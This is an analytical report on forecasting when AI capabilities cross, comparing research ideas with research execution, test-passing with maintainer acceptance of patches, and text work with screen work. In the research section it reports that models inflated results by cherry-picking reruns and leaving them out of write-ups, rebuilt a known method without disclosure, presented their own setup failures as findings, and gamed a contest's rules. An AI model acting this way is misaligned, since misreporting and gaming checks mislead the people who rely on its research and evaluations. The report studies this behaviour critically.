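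The agents' first ideas weren't the main problem either, since both graders said the agents' hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them when the tests failed. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budgets.

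The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Kirgis and colleagues see a possible generation-verification gap, meaning that models are better at judging research than at producing it. But they acknowledge that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

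Twelve of the paper's coauthors predicted the results before the experiments. Their median probability that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%, though two papers are too few to show whether that was a good estimate. They were too pessimistic about engineering, which turned out to be the agents' stronger skill. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

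The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. That could explain a narrow rejection, but neither paper was close to being accepted, and both exceeded the conference's page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

### Inventing a training method

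Epoch AI used a measurable target instead of human graders. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments.

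On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO did. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method scores the same as the baseline on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Kirgis and colleagues found no such behaviour in Opus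 4.8, which dropped its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success. Researchers try many methods that never become papers, so 15% of SDPO's gain doesn't mean 15% of what a typical researcher would achieve with the same budget.

A second set of tests gives better evidence about which skill is lagging. By the time Owen and Bye wrote up their results, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result.

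This is the research version of the running-total experiment, in which Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan so that only execution could fail. Supplying the idea did not close the gap, so the idea was not the only obstacle. Models that can do all the engineering for a project can still fail to make a known method work.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

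*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

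In the November round, Hong graded newer models by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but no model met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for having models check their own research.

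Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between the two rounds, while OpenAI's stayed the same. A line through Anthropic's two scores would reach 100% around January 2027, and a line through OpenAI's would never reach it. Two scores are too few to support either forecast, and comparing the rounds assumes that the tasks were equally hard and the marking equally strict in both.

The average also understates progress if Epoch removes tasks once models can do them. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The threshold date for this task has passed, and the remaining tasks are harder on average.

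### Has the leading skill changed?

AI agents have improved at engineering. In 2025, Si and colleagues considered agents too unreliable to carry out research ideas and hoped that future ones could do so. A year later, agents completed the engineering for two conference-level projects.

There is no similar evidence that models have become worse at proposing ideas. In the follow-up study, a 2024 model's ideas were about as good as those of experts, or slightly worse. In 2026, the agents' hypotheses resembled those of the researchers who had worked on the same questions, and Epoch AI found the models' research directions promising.

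Which skill leads depends mostly on whether carrying out research includes judgement, such as deciding whether an experiment was fair, whether a negative result should end a project and which finding matters. If it does, proposing ideas probably still leads. If carrying out research means only writing code and running experiments, it has overtaken proposing ideas, at least on projects like the two that Kirgis and colleagues chose. Judgement is the weakest skill in all the 2026 studies, and the 2024 test did not measure it in models.

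Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the test, even when both tests involve improving how a language model learns. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, where models try to make the training of a small language model more efficient, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%. In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, Sol did better than Fable 5. In an offline version of the speedrun, Prime Intellect found that the models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None came up with a fundamentally new method, so a model can close most of the gap to a human record with ideas similar to known ones.

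Fable did better in another contest, to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a July 2026 LessWrong post, credits Fable with introducing a new idea. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only adjusted what was already there, mostly by shortening the training schedule. As the post's title suggests, Fable also exploited the contest's rules, so its record doesn't measure research skill alone.

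### When a computer can check the idea

AI's discoveries in 2026 are strong evidence that models can come up with research ideas. They include proofs of famous open problems, which need original arguments as well as careful work. People often left the choice of approach to the model. *Q* (2026), a collection of quotations about AI discoveries, includes Anthropic's account of a result on the Riemann hypothesis that came before the full proof in November. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model.

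Models have also beaten experts on some AI research problems that a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues list examples such as speeding up the training of small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones.

Automatic checking makes a low success rate much less important. Suppose that one idea in a thousand works and a system tries 5,000 independent ideas. The chance that at least one works is:

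1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If a model proposes 5,000 research ideas and five of them work, a perfect checker will find those five. A judge who accepts 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones will accept about 504 on average, of which four or five work. Someone still has to try hundreds of ideas to find them, and in open-ended research each trial can take weeks.

The discoveries are therefore strong evidence that models can produce excellent ideas, but weaker evidence about how good their typical idea is or how well they recognise good ones. The rejected papers are consistent with both conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no reliable way to tell whether an approach was worth another day of work, while a system writing a formal proof can check every step.

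Forecasting the automation of AI research requires knowing how much of that research has results a computer can check. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions. If most of that progress comes from improving results on known measures, AI could greatly speed up research there even while its judgement lags.

### The missing trend data

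Nobody can calculate a crossing date for this pair from the published studies, because each combines the two skills differently.

| Study | Source of the idea | Carried out by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People | 3.41 out of 10 |
| Si and colleagues | People | People | 3.97 out of 10 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% of the human method's gain |
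| Owen and Bye | People | Fable 5, with the paper supplied | Less than the human method's gain |

A better study would have both people and AI agents carry out the same human and AI ideas, and have the same experts grade all the results blind. Comparing the results of human and AI ideas carried out by the same kind of researcher would measure the models' skill at proposing ideas, while the difference between people and agents on the same ideas would measure the agents' skill at carrying out research. Si and colleagues have done the half in which people carry out the ideas.

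Repeating the study for each generation of models would give a trend but would be expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, their 43 projects and 181 reviews cost about $120,000, excluding computing. Even with that many projects, the final difference of 0.56 points between human and AI ideas could have been due to chance. A change of that size from one year to the next would be just as hard to detect, so a useful trend would need many more projects.

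It would also need new questions every time. Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper before Epoch AI finished writing up its test, and one of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is now public. New questions prevent models from reproducing memorized answers, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones, and a forecaster could mistake the difference for progress. Running the same older model on each new set would help separate changes in difficulty from progress.

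Some of this work has begun. Epoch AI has already repeated its staff tasks with newer models and plans to repeat and expand its test of inventing methods. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Neither project, as designed so far, gives separate scores for proposing and carrying out the same ideas.

Records of how research projects develop could fill part of the gap by showing whether a project failed because of its idea, an experiment or a decision to stop. But Li and Chen compared 35 AI research agents and found that none keeps a full record of how an idea changed, what evidence changed it and why.

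For small language models, the public record of the NanoGPT speed contest is a partial substitute. It lists successive improvements and marks those made with AI's help, according to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*. The deep contributions that the post lists, including Muon, a training method that cut the time by 21% in October 2024, came from people. A forecaster could track how often AI contributes a change that deep. But the record leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show whether AI's ideas are getting better or models are just trying more of them.

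## Passing software tests and writing code that maintainers accept

Software has the paired scores that research lacks, because automatic tests and human maintainers can judge the same code. A developer proposes a change to an open-source program by submitting a set of edits called a patch, and a maintainer decides whether to merge the patch into the program.

A maintainer may reject a patch that passes every test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which a model had to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed where the new function sends its output, the first line of each of these warnings would be sent to a different place from the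 rest, so the maintainer considered this grounds for rejection.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two standards using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the problems. Five models wrote the patches, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in September 2025). METR did not tell the maintainers whether a patch came from a person or a model.

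The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of them, though on average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an adjusted score of 100% means that the maintainers accept a model's patches as often as human ones. A model whose patches they accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

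After this adjustment, acceptance scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejected patches only had untidy code or ignored the project's conventions, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. This could be unfair to the models. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. In a small check of 27 problems, however, METR found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests.

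The human baseline is a bigger source of uncertainty, and METR's error margins don't include it. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between about 18 and 30 points.

### When would the two scores meet?

On METR's adjusted scale, the two scores are equal when maintainers accept 68% of the AI patches that pass the tests, the same rate as for human patches. In the study, they accepted about 37% of the passing AI patches. The crossing date is therefore when maintainers are as likely to accept a passing patch from a model as one from a person.

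METR fitted a straight line to each set of scores. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The gap was widening, so the lines never meet in the future.

The forecast depends on which data are used. METR also fitted the lines without GPT-5, which was not the best model on this benchmark when it came out, and fitted them separately for each project. The table shows the results of applying Fieller's method to METR's figures, assuming that the errors in the gap and the slopes are independent. The times count from spring 2025, the middle of the period the data cover, because METR's gaps are averages over that period.

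| Data | Average gap | Yearly change in gap (standard error) | Best estimate of crossing | Earliest crossing in the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 points | +9.6 (5.5) | Never | 20 years |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 points | +4.1 (12.1) | Never | 1 year |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 points | −12.1 (10.0) | 18 months | 6 months |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 points | +21.4 (7.6) | Never | Never |
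| pytest only | 43.1 points | +23.7 (10.5) | Never | Never |

In all five rows, the range also includes "never". A forecaster studying these five models over the same fifteen months would have predicted a crossing in October 2026 from the scikit-learn patches alone, but would have concluded from the Sphinx patches alone that the gap was growing by more than 20 points a year.

In the row without GPT-5, the size of the gap is clear, at nearly seven times its standard error, but the slopes are very uncertain. The yearly change could plausibly be anything from a narrowing of 20 points to a widening of 28, so the crossing could have come in spring 2026 or might never come. Removing GPT-5, one of five models, more than halved the estimated widening.

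Even these ranges are too narrow, because METR's standard errors for the trends include the uncertainty in each model's score but not the uncertainty from the choice of models, which evidently matters a lot.

The adjustment for the human baseline also affects the conclusion. Dividing by 0.68 makes every acceptance score about 47% larger, which makes the line through them steeper. Without the adjustment, the gap widened by 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, which is strong evidence of a real difference, but the adjusted result falls short of the usual 5% significance level.

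The "20 years" in the first row is not a literal forecast, because test scores rose by about 28 points a year and a line at that slope passes 100% around the end of 2026. METR's data can rule out a crossing while both lines are still plausible, but they provide no evidence about 2045.

A threshold date is easier to estimate, though still rough. METR's figures imply that adjusted acceptance averaged about 32% and rose by about 18 points a year. At that rate, maintainers would accept a model's patches as often as human-written ones around the end of 2028. The same calculation in log-odds gives a date about a year earlier. Both dates depend on a real rise in acceptance, which is disputed.

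### Did acceptance rise at all?

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about METR's data, compares three descriptions of the acceptance scores: a gentle upward line, a single step up followed by a plateau, and a constant. For each of the five models, it fits each description to the other four models' scores and predicts the score left out.

| Description | Average squared error | Typical error |
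|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| Step, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The constant predicted best. The post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

That conclusion is much too strong. The typical errors differ by less than a point and a half and come from only five predictions. The method also favours simple descriptions when data are scarce. For example, when it leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rising line is fitted to four models and extended back eight months, so a small error in its slope becomes a large error in the prediction. The result is a good reason not to trust METR's rising line, but weak evidence that the true trend was flat.

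The rejections also show progress that an accept-or-reject score misses. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were patches that passed the tests and were rejected only for poor code quality. The next Anthropic model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved code quality. However, the gap still widened by about 10 points a year when METR gave partial credit by counting any patch that passed the tests and that maintainers rated as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

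The choice of models also makes it hard to identify a trend. METR concentrated on Anthropic because its models had led this benchmark for most of its history. Three of the five models were mid-priced Sonnets, one was a larger Opus, and one was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. Some of the apparent plateau could therefore come from switching between product lines and companies. The sample also ends before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a large step forward. The blog post acknowledges those reports but points out that people had said the same about new models throughout 2025.

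### Fifty minutes or eight

METR also converted both sets of scores into time horizons.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests (95 problems) | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

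METR describes the difference for Sonnet 4.5 as roughly sevenfold, though the rounded figures give a factor of 6.25. In one chart, METR gives the average difference between the two horizons as 27.5 hours, but the unit should be minutes, since the rows above differ by an average of 27.4 minutes.

A factor of six or seven is 2.6 to 2.8 doublings, or a lag of 11 or 12 months at METR's recent doubling time of 131 days. The dates in the table imply a similar lag. Sonnet 4.5 reached eight minutes by the maintainers' standard in September 2025. Models first passed eight minutes by the tests' standard between June 2024 and February 2025, probably around September 2024.

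The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, expected gaps of this kind to close fast. Becker reasoned that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap doesn't last long. For Sonnet 4.5's gap, that pace implies models would reach a 50-minute horizon by the maintainers' standard between May 2026 and early 2027. That could happen even if the two horizons stayed a factor of six apart.

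The horizons are rough because the benchmark sorts tasks into broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to extrapolate beyond most of the tasks to get horizons as short as two minutes. The ratio between the two horizons rises from about 2 to about 20, then falls to about 6 across the five models. METR's 95% range for the difference in doubling times is −158 to 2 months, and METR draws no conclusion from it.

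### No chance to revise

METR warns that its results don't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model submitted one patch and got no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompts and tools could fix many of the code quality problems. The maintainers also could not run the project's normal automatic checks, and METR asked them not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which helped the models.

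Later evidence supports METR's point about tools. *Needle in the Repo*, a benchmark from March 2026, checks whether a model's edits work and whether they keep the program easy to maintain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 6 of 21 tasks when it could only reply to a request and 12 when it worked as an agent. But across all the models and set-ups, 64 of the 239 results that behaved correctly (27%) still had the wrong structure.

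### Scores for newer models

A benchmark called Senior SWE-Bench comes closest to continuing METR's comparison. It gives each model a "basic" score for passing behavioural tests and a "tasteful" score for passing them with good-quality code. For the tasteful score, AI judges consider whether the patch takes a good approach, fits the existing code and is no larger than necessary.

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
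|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 44% | 30.5% | 14 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 27 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 23 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 23 | 0.9 |

The scores for the first two models come from Ehrenberg (2026), *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, and those for the last two come from Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*. Ehrenberg describes Opus 5's basic score as "a 40% improvement" on Opus 4.8's. This must be a relative improvement, because a rise of 40 percentage points would put Opus 4.8's basic score at 22%, below its tasteful score.

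The gap roughly doubled between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because Opus 5 got much better at passing tests and only slightly better at writing tasteful code. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, test scores did not change, while tasteful scores rose by nearly five points. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first pair of models would predict that the gap keeps growing, but one who used the second pair would predict that tasteful scores overtake test scores after about five more releases. The July test had 95 tasks, so a change of five points could easily be chance.

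Revising the benchmark can change scores as much as the progress it measures. Snorkel AI originally gave Claude Fable 5 a tasteful score of 29.1%. For the July revision, it changed the set of tasks, ran each one three times and used stricter judging, and the same model scored 34.7%. This 5.6-point rise is larger than the rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

FrontierCode grades code by criteria that maintainers wrote. In June 2026, the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks. But the published results combine correctness and quality, so they don't show the gap between the two, and they don't form a long series. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, which Epoch AI lists as a separate benchmark.

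The tests that METR used are also getting less informative. Simon Willison published SWE-bench results from early 2026 in which Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.8%, Opus 4.5 76.8% and Opus 4.6 75.6%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "flawed". Epoch AI also upgraded its software set-up in February 2026, after the runs that METR studied, so adding newer models to METR's chart would mix two set-ups.

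### Acceptance at work

Companies have records of real decisions about whether to accept code from models newer than Sonnet 4.5. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out during the study period, but the records don't show which model a developer used.

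As the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%, its merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. The rate would have fallen much further if reviewers had rejected half of the AI-written ones. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, they found that AI-written pull requests were merged as often as others.

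There was no sign that lenient reviewers had let through code that later needed undoing. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature.

These figures look like a crossing, but they measure something different from METR's study. A developer at this company could correct the model's work before submitting it and revise it after a review, so the merge rate describes people and models working together. The reviewers' standard was also changing:

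| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

A steady merge rate could mean that the models had improved, that developers were fixing the models' output, or that reviewers had become less strict. He and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they warn that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automatic. Their data on reversals and bug fixes make a sudden fall in quality unlikely, but don't rule out slower damage, such as code that gets harder to maintain.

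Acceptance rates in open-source projects don't provide a better trend to extrapolate. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that merge rates for agents' pull requests fluctuated from quarter to quarter, peaking at 68.2%, with no steady rise or fall. Merge rates for human pull requests also fluctuated, though less, so some of the variation in the agents' rates probably had nothing to do with AI.

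Maintainers also accept patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which agents tried to speed up programs. Nine brought no significant gain or made the main task slower. Nearly half changed how the program behaved on inputs that the patches' tests didn't cover. METR's maintainers knew they were being studied and earned a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so their standard was probably stricter than in everyday practice.

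### Skills that a computer can grade

Passing tests may have become the leading skill because developers can train models on it directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A test suite works well as the grader because it can score thousands of attempts cheaply and consistently.

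A maintainer's judgement takes much more work to obtain. Lu and colleagues report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, writing criteria and checking that a lazy programmer couldn't satisfy them with bad code. They found tests easier to improve, since every solution is either right or wrong and a tester can look at each mistake separately. Quality criteria have to rank several correct solutions, and experts have to decide how much each fault matters.

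If the reward depends only on tests, a model gains nothing from code that is short, clear or consistent with the rest of the program. It can even gain from faults that the tests don't detect. Rewarding only final answers seems to have had a similar effect in mathematics.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. It predicts a gap like the one METR measured, and it fits Opus 5's results, where the test score jumped but the tasteful score changed little. But a patch that fails the tests can't be acceptable under METR's rules, so some gap would exist however the companies trained their models. A convincing experiment would be to train two copies of one model, rewarding the first for passing tests and the second for satisfying maintainers, and compare the copies on both scores.

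Models with similar test scores can have different lags. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but Sonnet 4.5's horizon by the maintainers' standard was four times as long as GPT-5's. Anthropic did something differently that improved acceptance without much higher test scores.

Developers can now turn more of a maintainer's judgement into automatic checks. FrontierCode runs a model's own tests on the original, faulty program, where they should fail, and limits which files a patch may change. AI judges score style and design. Lu and colleagues have offered the evaluation to all AI developers. If companies start rewarding models for passing checks like these, acceptance could improve much faster than its past trend suggests. Measured acceptance could also rise faster than real quality if models learn to produce whatever the AI judges score highly, so a forecaster would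 still need human maintainers to review a sample of patches.

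## Working in text and working on a screen

A model can change a column of figures in a spreadsheet by writing a short program, or by looking at a picture of the screen and clicking on the cells as a person would. Tests of the two methods use different tasks, so the fairest comparison is between time horizons.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared work in text with work on a screen in July 2025, using nine existing benchmarks. On software, mathematics contests and science questions, models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more that doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by sight, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates.

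### A time horizon from a single percentage

METR's original method uses each model's result on each task, but most benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. METR therefore assumed the steepness it had found on its own software tasks, where each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon at which the curve's average success rate matched the published score.

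The main test of screen work was OSWorld, in which a model operates an ordinary desktop computer. People took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded 72.36% of the time. METR divided the human times by that success rate, to allow for tasks being harder when people often fail them, which makes the median 155 seconds. In 2025, Epoch AI gave the best system's score as 42.5%, or −0.30 in log-odds. If every task took the median time, the horizon would be:

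h = 155 seconds × 2^(−0.30 / 0.6) ≈ 110 seconds

That is 27 to 110 times shorter than 50 to 200 minutes, so even this simplified version gives roughly the gap that METR reported.

The estimate is noisy. When METR tried the shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. But METR warns of large errors when a horizon is far from a benchmark's typical task length, and of high uncertainty about OSWorld. In the same article, it gives the gap as about 50 times in one place and about 100 in another, a difference of one doubling.

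Elicitation matters even more. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results on a revised version of the test. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 56.0% inside agent software made by Simular. By METR's method, that difference equals a fivefold increase in the horizon, or about ten months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

The time a person needs may also be a poorer guide to difficulty for screen tasks than for coding tasks. People testing the tasks in *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering five operating systems, needed the most steps on macOS (89 on average) but finished those tasks fastest, in 165 seconds. Android tasks took them 46 steps and 207 seconds.

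### The date implied by the gap

A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At a doubling time of four months, screen work would take 21 to 27 months to reach the level software work had in mid-2025, so it would get there between spring and autumn 2027. METR likewise described screen work as about two years behind.

The forecast is sensitive to the doubling time. A doubling time of two months would bring the date forward to mid-2026, and one of six months could delay it to late 2028.

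There is no crossing date, because software horizons would keep growing at a similar pace and screen work would stay about two years behind.

METR did not treat equal growth as a rule. It had hardly any data from domains with short horizons and did not know whether they would catch up or stagnate. Self-driving was an exception in its comparison, as the horizon for Tesla's system, based on how far it drove before a person took over, doubled only about every 20 months.

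### What happened on OSWorld

The table gives the best verified scores for single models on the revised test. The horizons come from the simplified calculation above, so they are rough.

| Date of result | Model | Score | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 2 minutes |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8 minutes |
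| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | 13 minutes |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 21 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every three and a half months, slightly faster than the forecast of four months. The last figure is the least certain, because small differences in score near the top of a test change the horizon a lot. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on the same day, which implies a horizon of 17 minutes.

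The date when models matched people depends on what counts as a model. In December 2025, a system combining Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. The same software with Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% with one attempt. In February 2026, an agent system reached 74.5% without repeated attempts. Single models passed the human score in April, when Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and Holo3 scored 80.4%. These dates are approximate because the human score comes from the original version of OSWorld.

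Extrapolating from Sonnet 4's score with a four-month doubling time would have put a single model at the human level around the end of March 2026, which was almost exactly right. Epoch AI was more optimistic and expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025. The first verified score above that level came in July 2026, when an agent system reached 90.2%.

The gap between screen work and software did not close in the meantime. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon at about 8 to 12 hours, depending on the fit, while the best single model on OSWorld had a horizon of about 8 minutes. The ratio was 60 to 90, still within the range METR had reported the previous summer. Tracking the ratio further is hard because METR considers software horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

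### Human-level scores with a short horizon

A model can match people on OSWorld and still have a time horizon of eight minutes, because the tasks are so short. Such a model completes about 72% of tasks that take people around two minutes, which is little evidence of how it would do on work that takes an afternoon.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested such work in June with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One task has the model file an expense claim using a policy document, bank records and receipts from several applications, and a new email can change the requirements partway through. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the revised OSWorld but completed 20.6% of the new tasks.

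METR's curve can account for both scores. A score of 83.5% on the short tasks implies a horizon of about 17 minutes. On a task of 96 minutes, a model with that horizon should succeed with probability:

σ(0.6 × log₂(17 / 96)) ≈ 18%

The close match is partly luck, because task length explains only some of the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, fewer than the curve would suggest, and none of those longer than 163 minutes. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the models. For example, one booking site had a moving pop-up window that a person can close easily, but a model that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be. XLANG Lab concludes that time-horizon trends from software apply only partly to operating a computer.

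Scores on long tasks have since risen quickly. According to the AI tools company Vellum, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in the August version of OSWorld 2.0. The simplified calculation converts this to a horizon of about 65 minutes, within the range that software had reached in mid-2025. Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, so screen work may have reached that range roughly half a year earlier than a four-month doubling time implies. But half a year is only one and a half doublings, and the method could easily be wrong by that much. The August version also changed the test.

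The latest results are from another version, OSWorld 2.1, and include partial credit for unfinished tasks. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed scores of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later that month.

Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3% includes credit for unfinished tasks, so it may finish far fewer than nine tasks in ten. On the August tasks, Fable 5.1's partial score was 77.9%, nearly twice its rate of finished tasks. Part of the rise since then comes from the new version of the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5% in Anthropic's comparison, but 72.6% on the August tasks that work offline, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

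### Is seeing the obstacle?

In the early OSWorld experiments, the models' main problem appeared to be poor visual perception. OSWorld reports that more than 75% of 550 examined failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Models often described the right step and then clicked in the wrong place, which the paper calls "strong planning but weak execution capabilities".

But METR also found a horizon about 50 times shorter on WebArena than in other domains. Models on WebArena can read the underlying text of a web page instead of looking at it, so difficulty seeing the screen can't explain that result.

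Clicking has since become much more accurate. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items in screenshots of professional software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% and GPT-6 Astra 92.7%. XLANG Lab attributes most failures on its long tasks to problems other than clicking, such as models forgetting requirements, missing messages that arrived during the work, or guessing instead of asking the user. Models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

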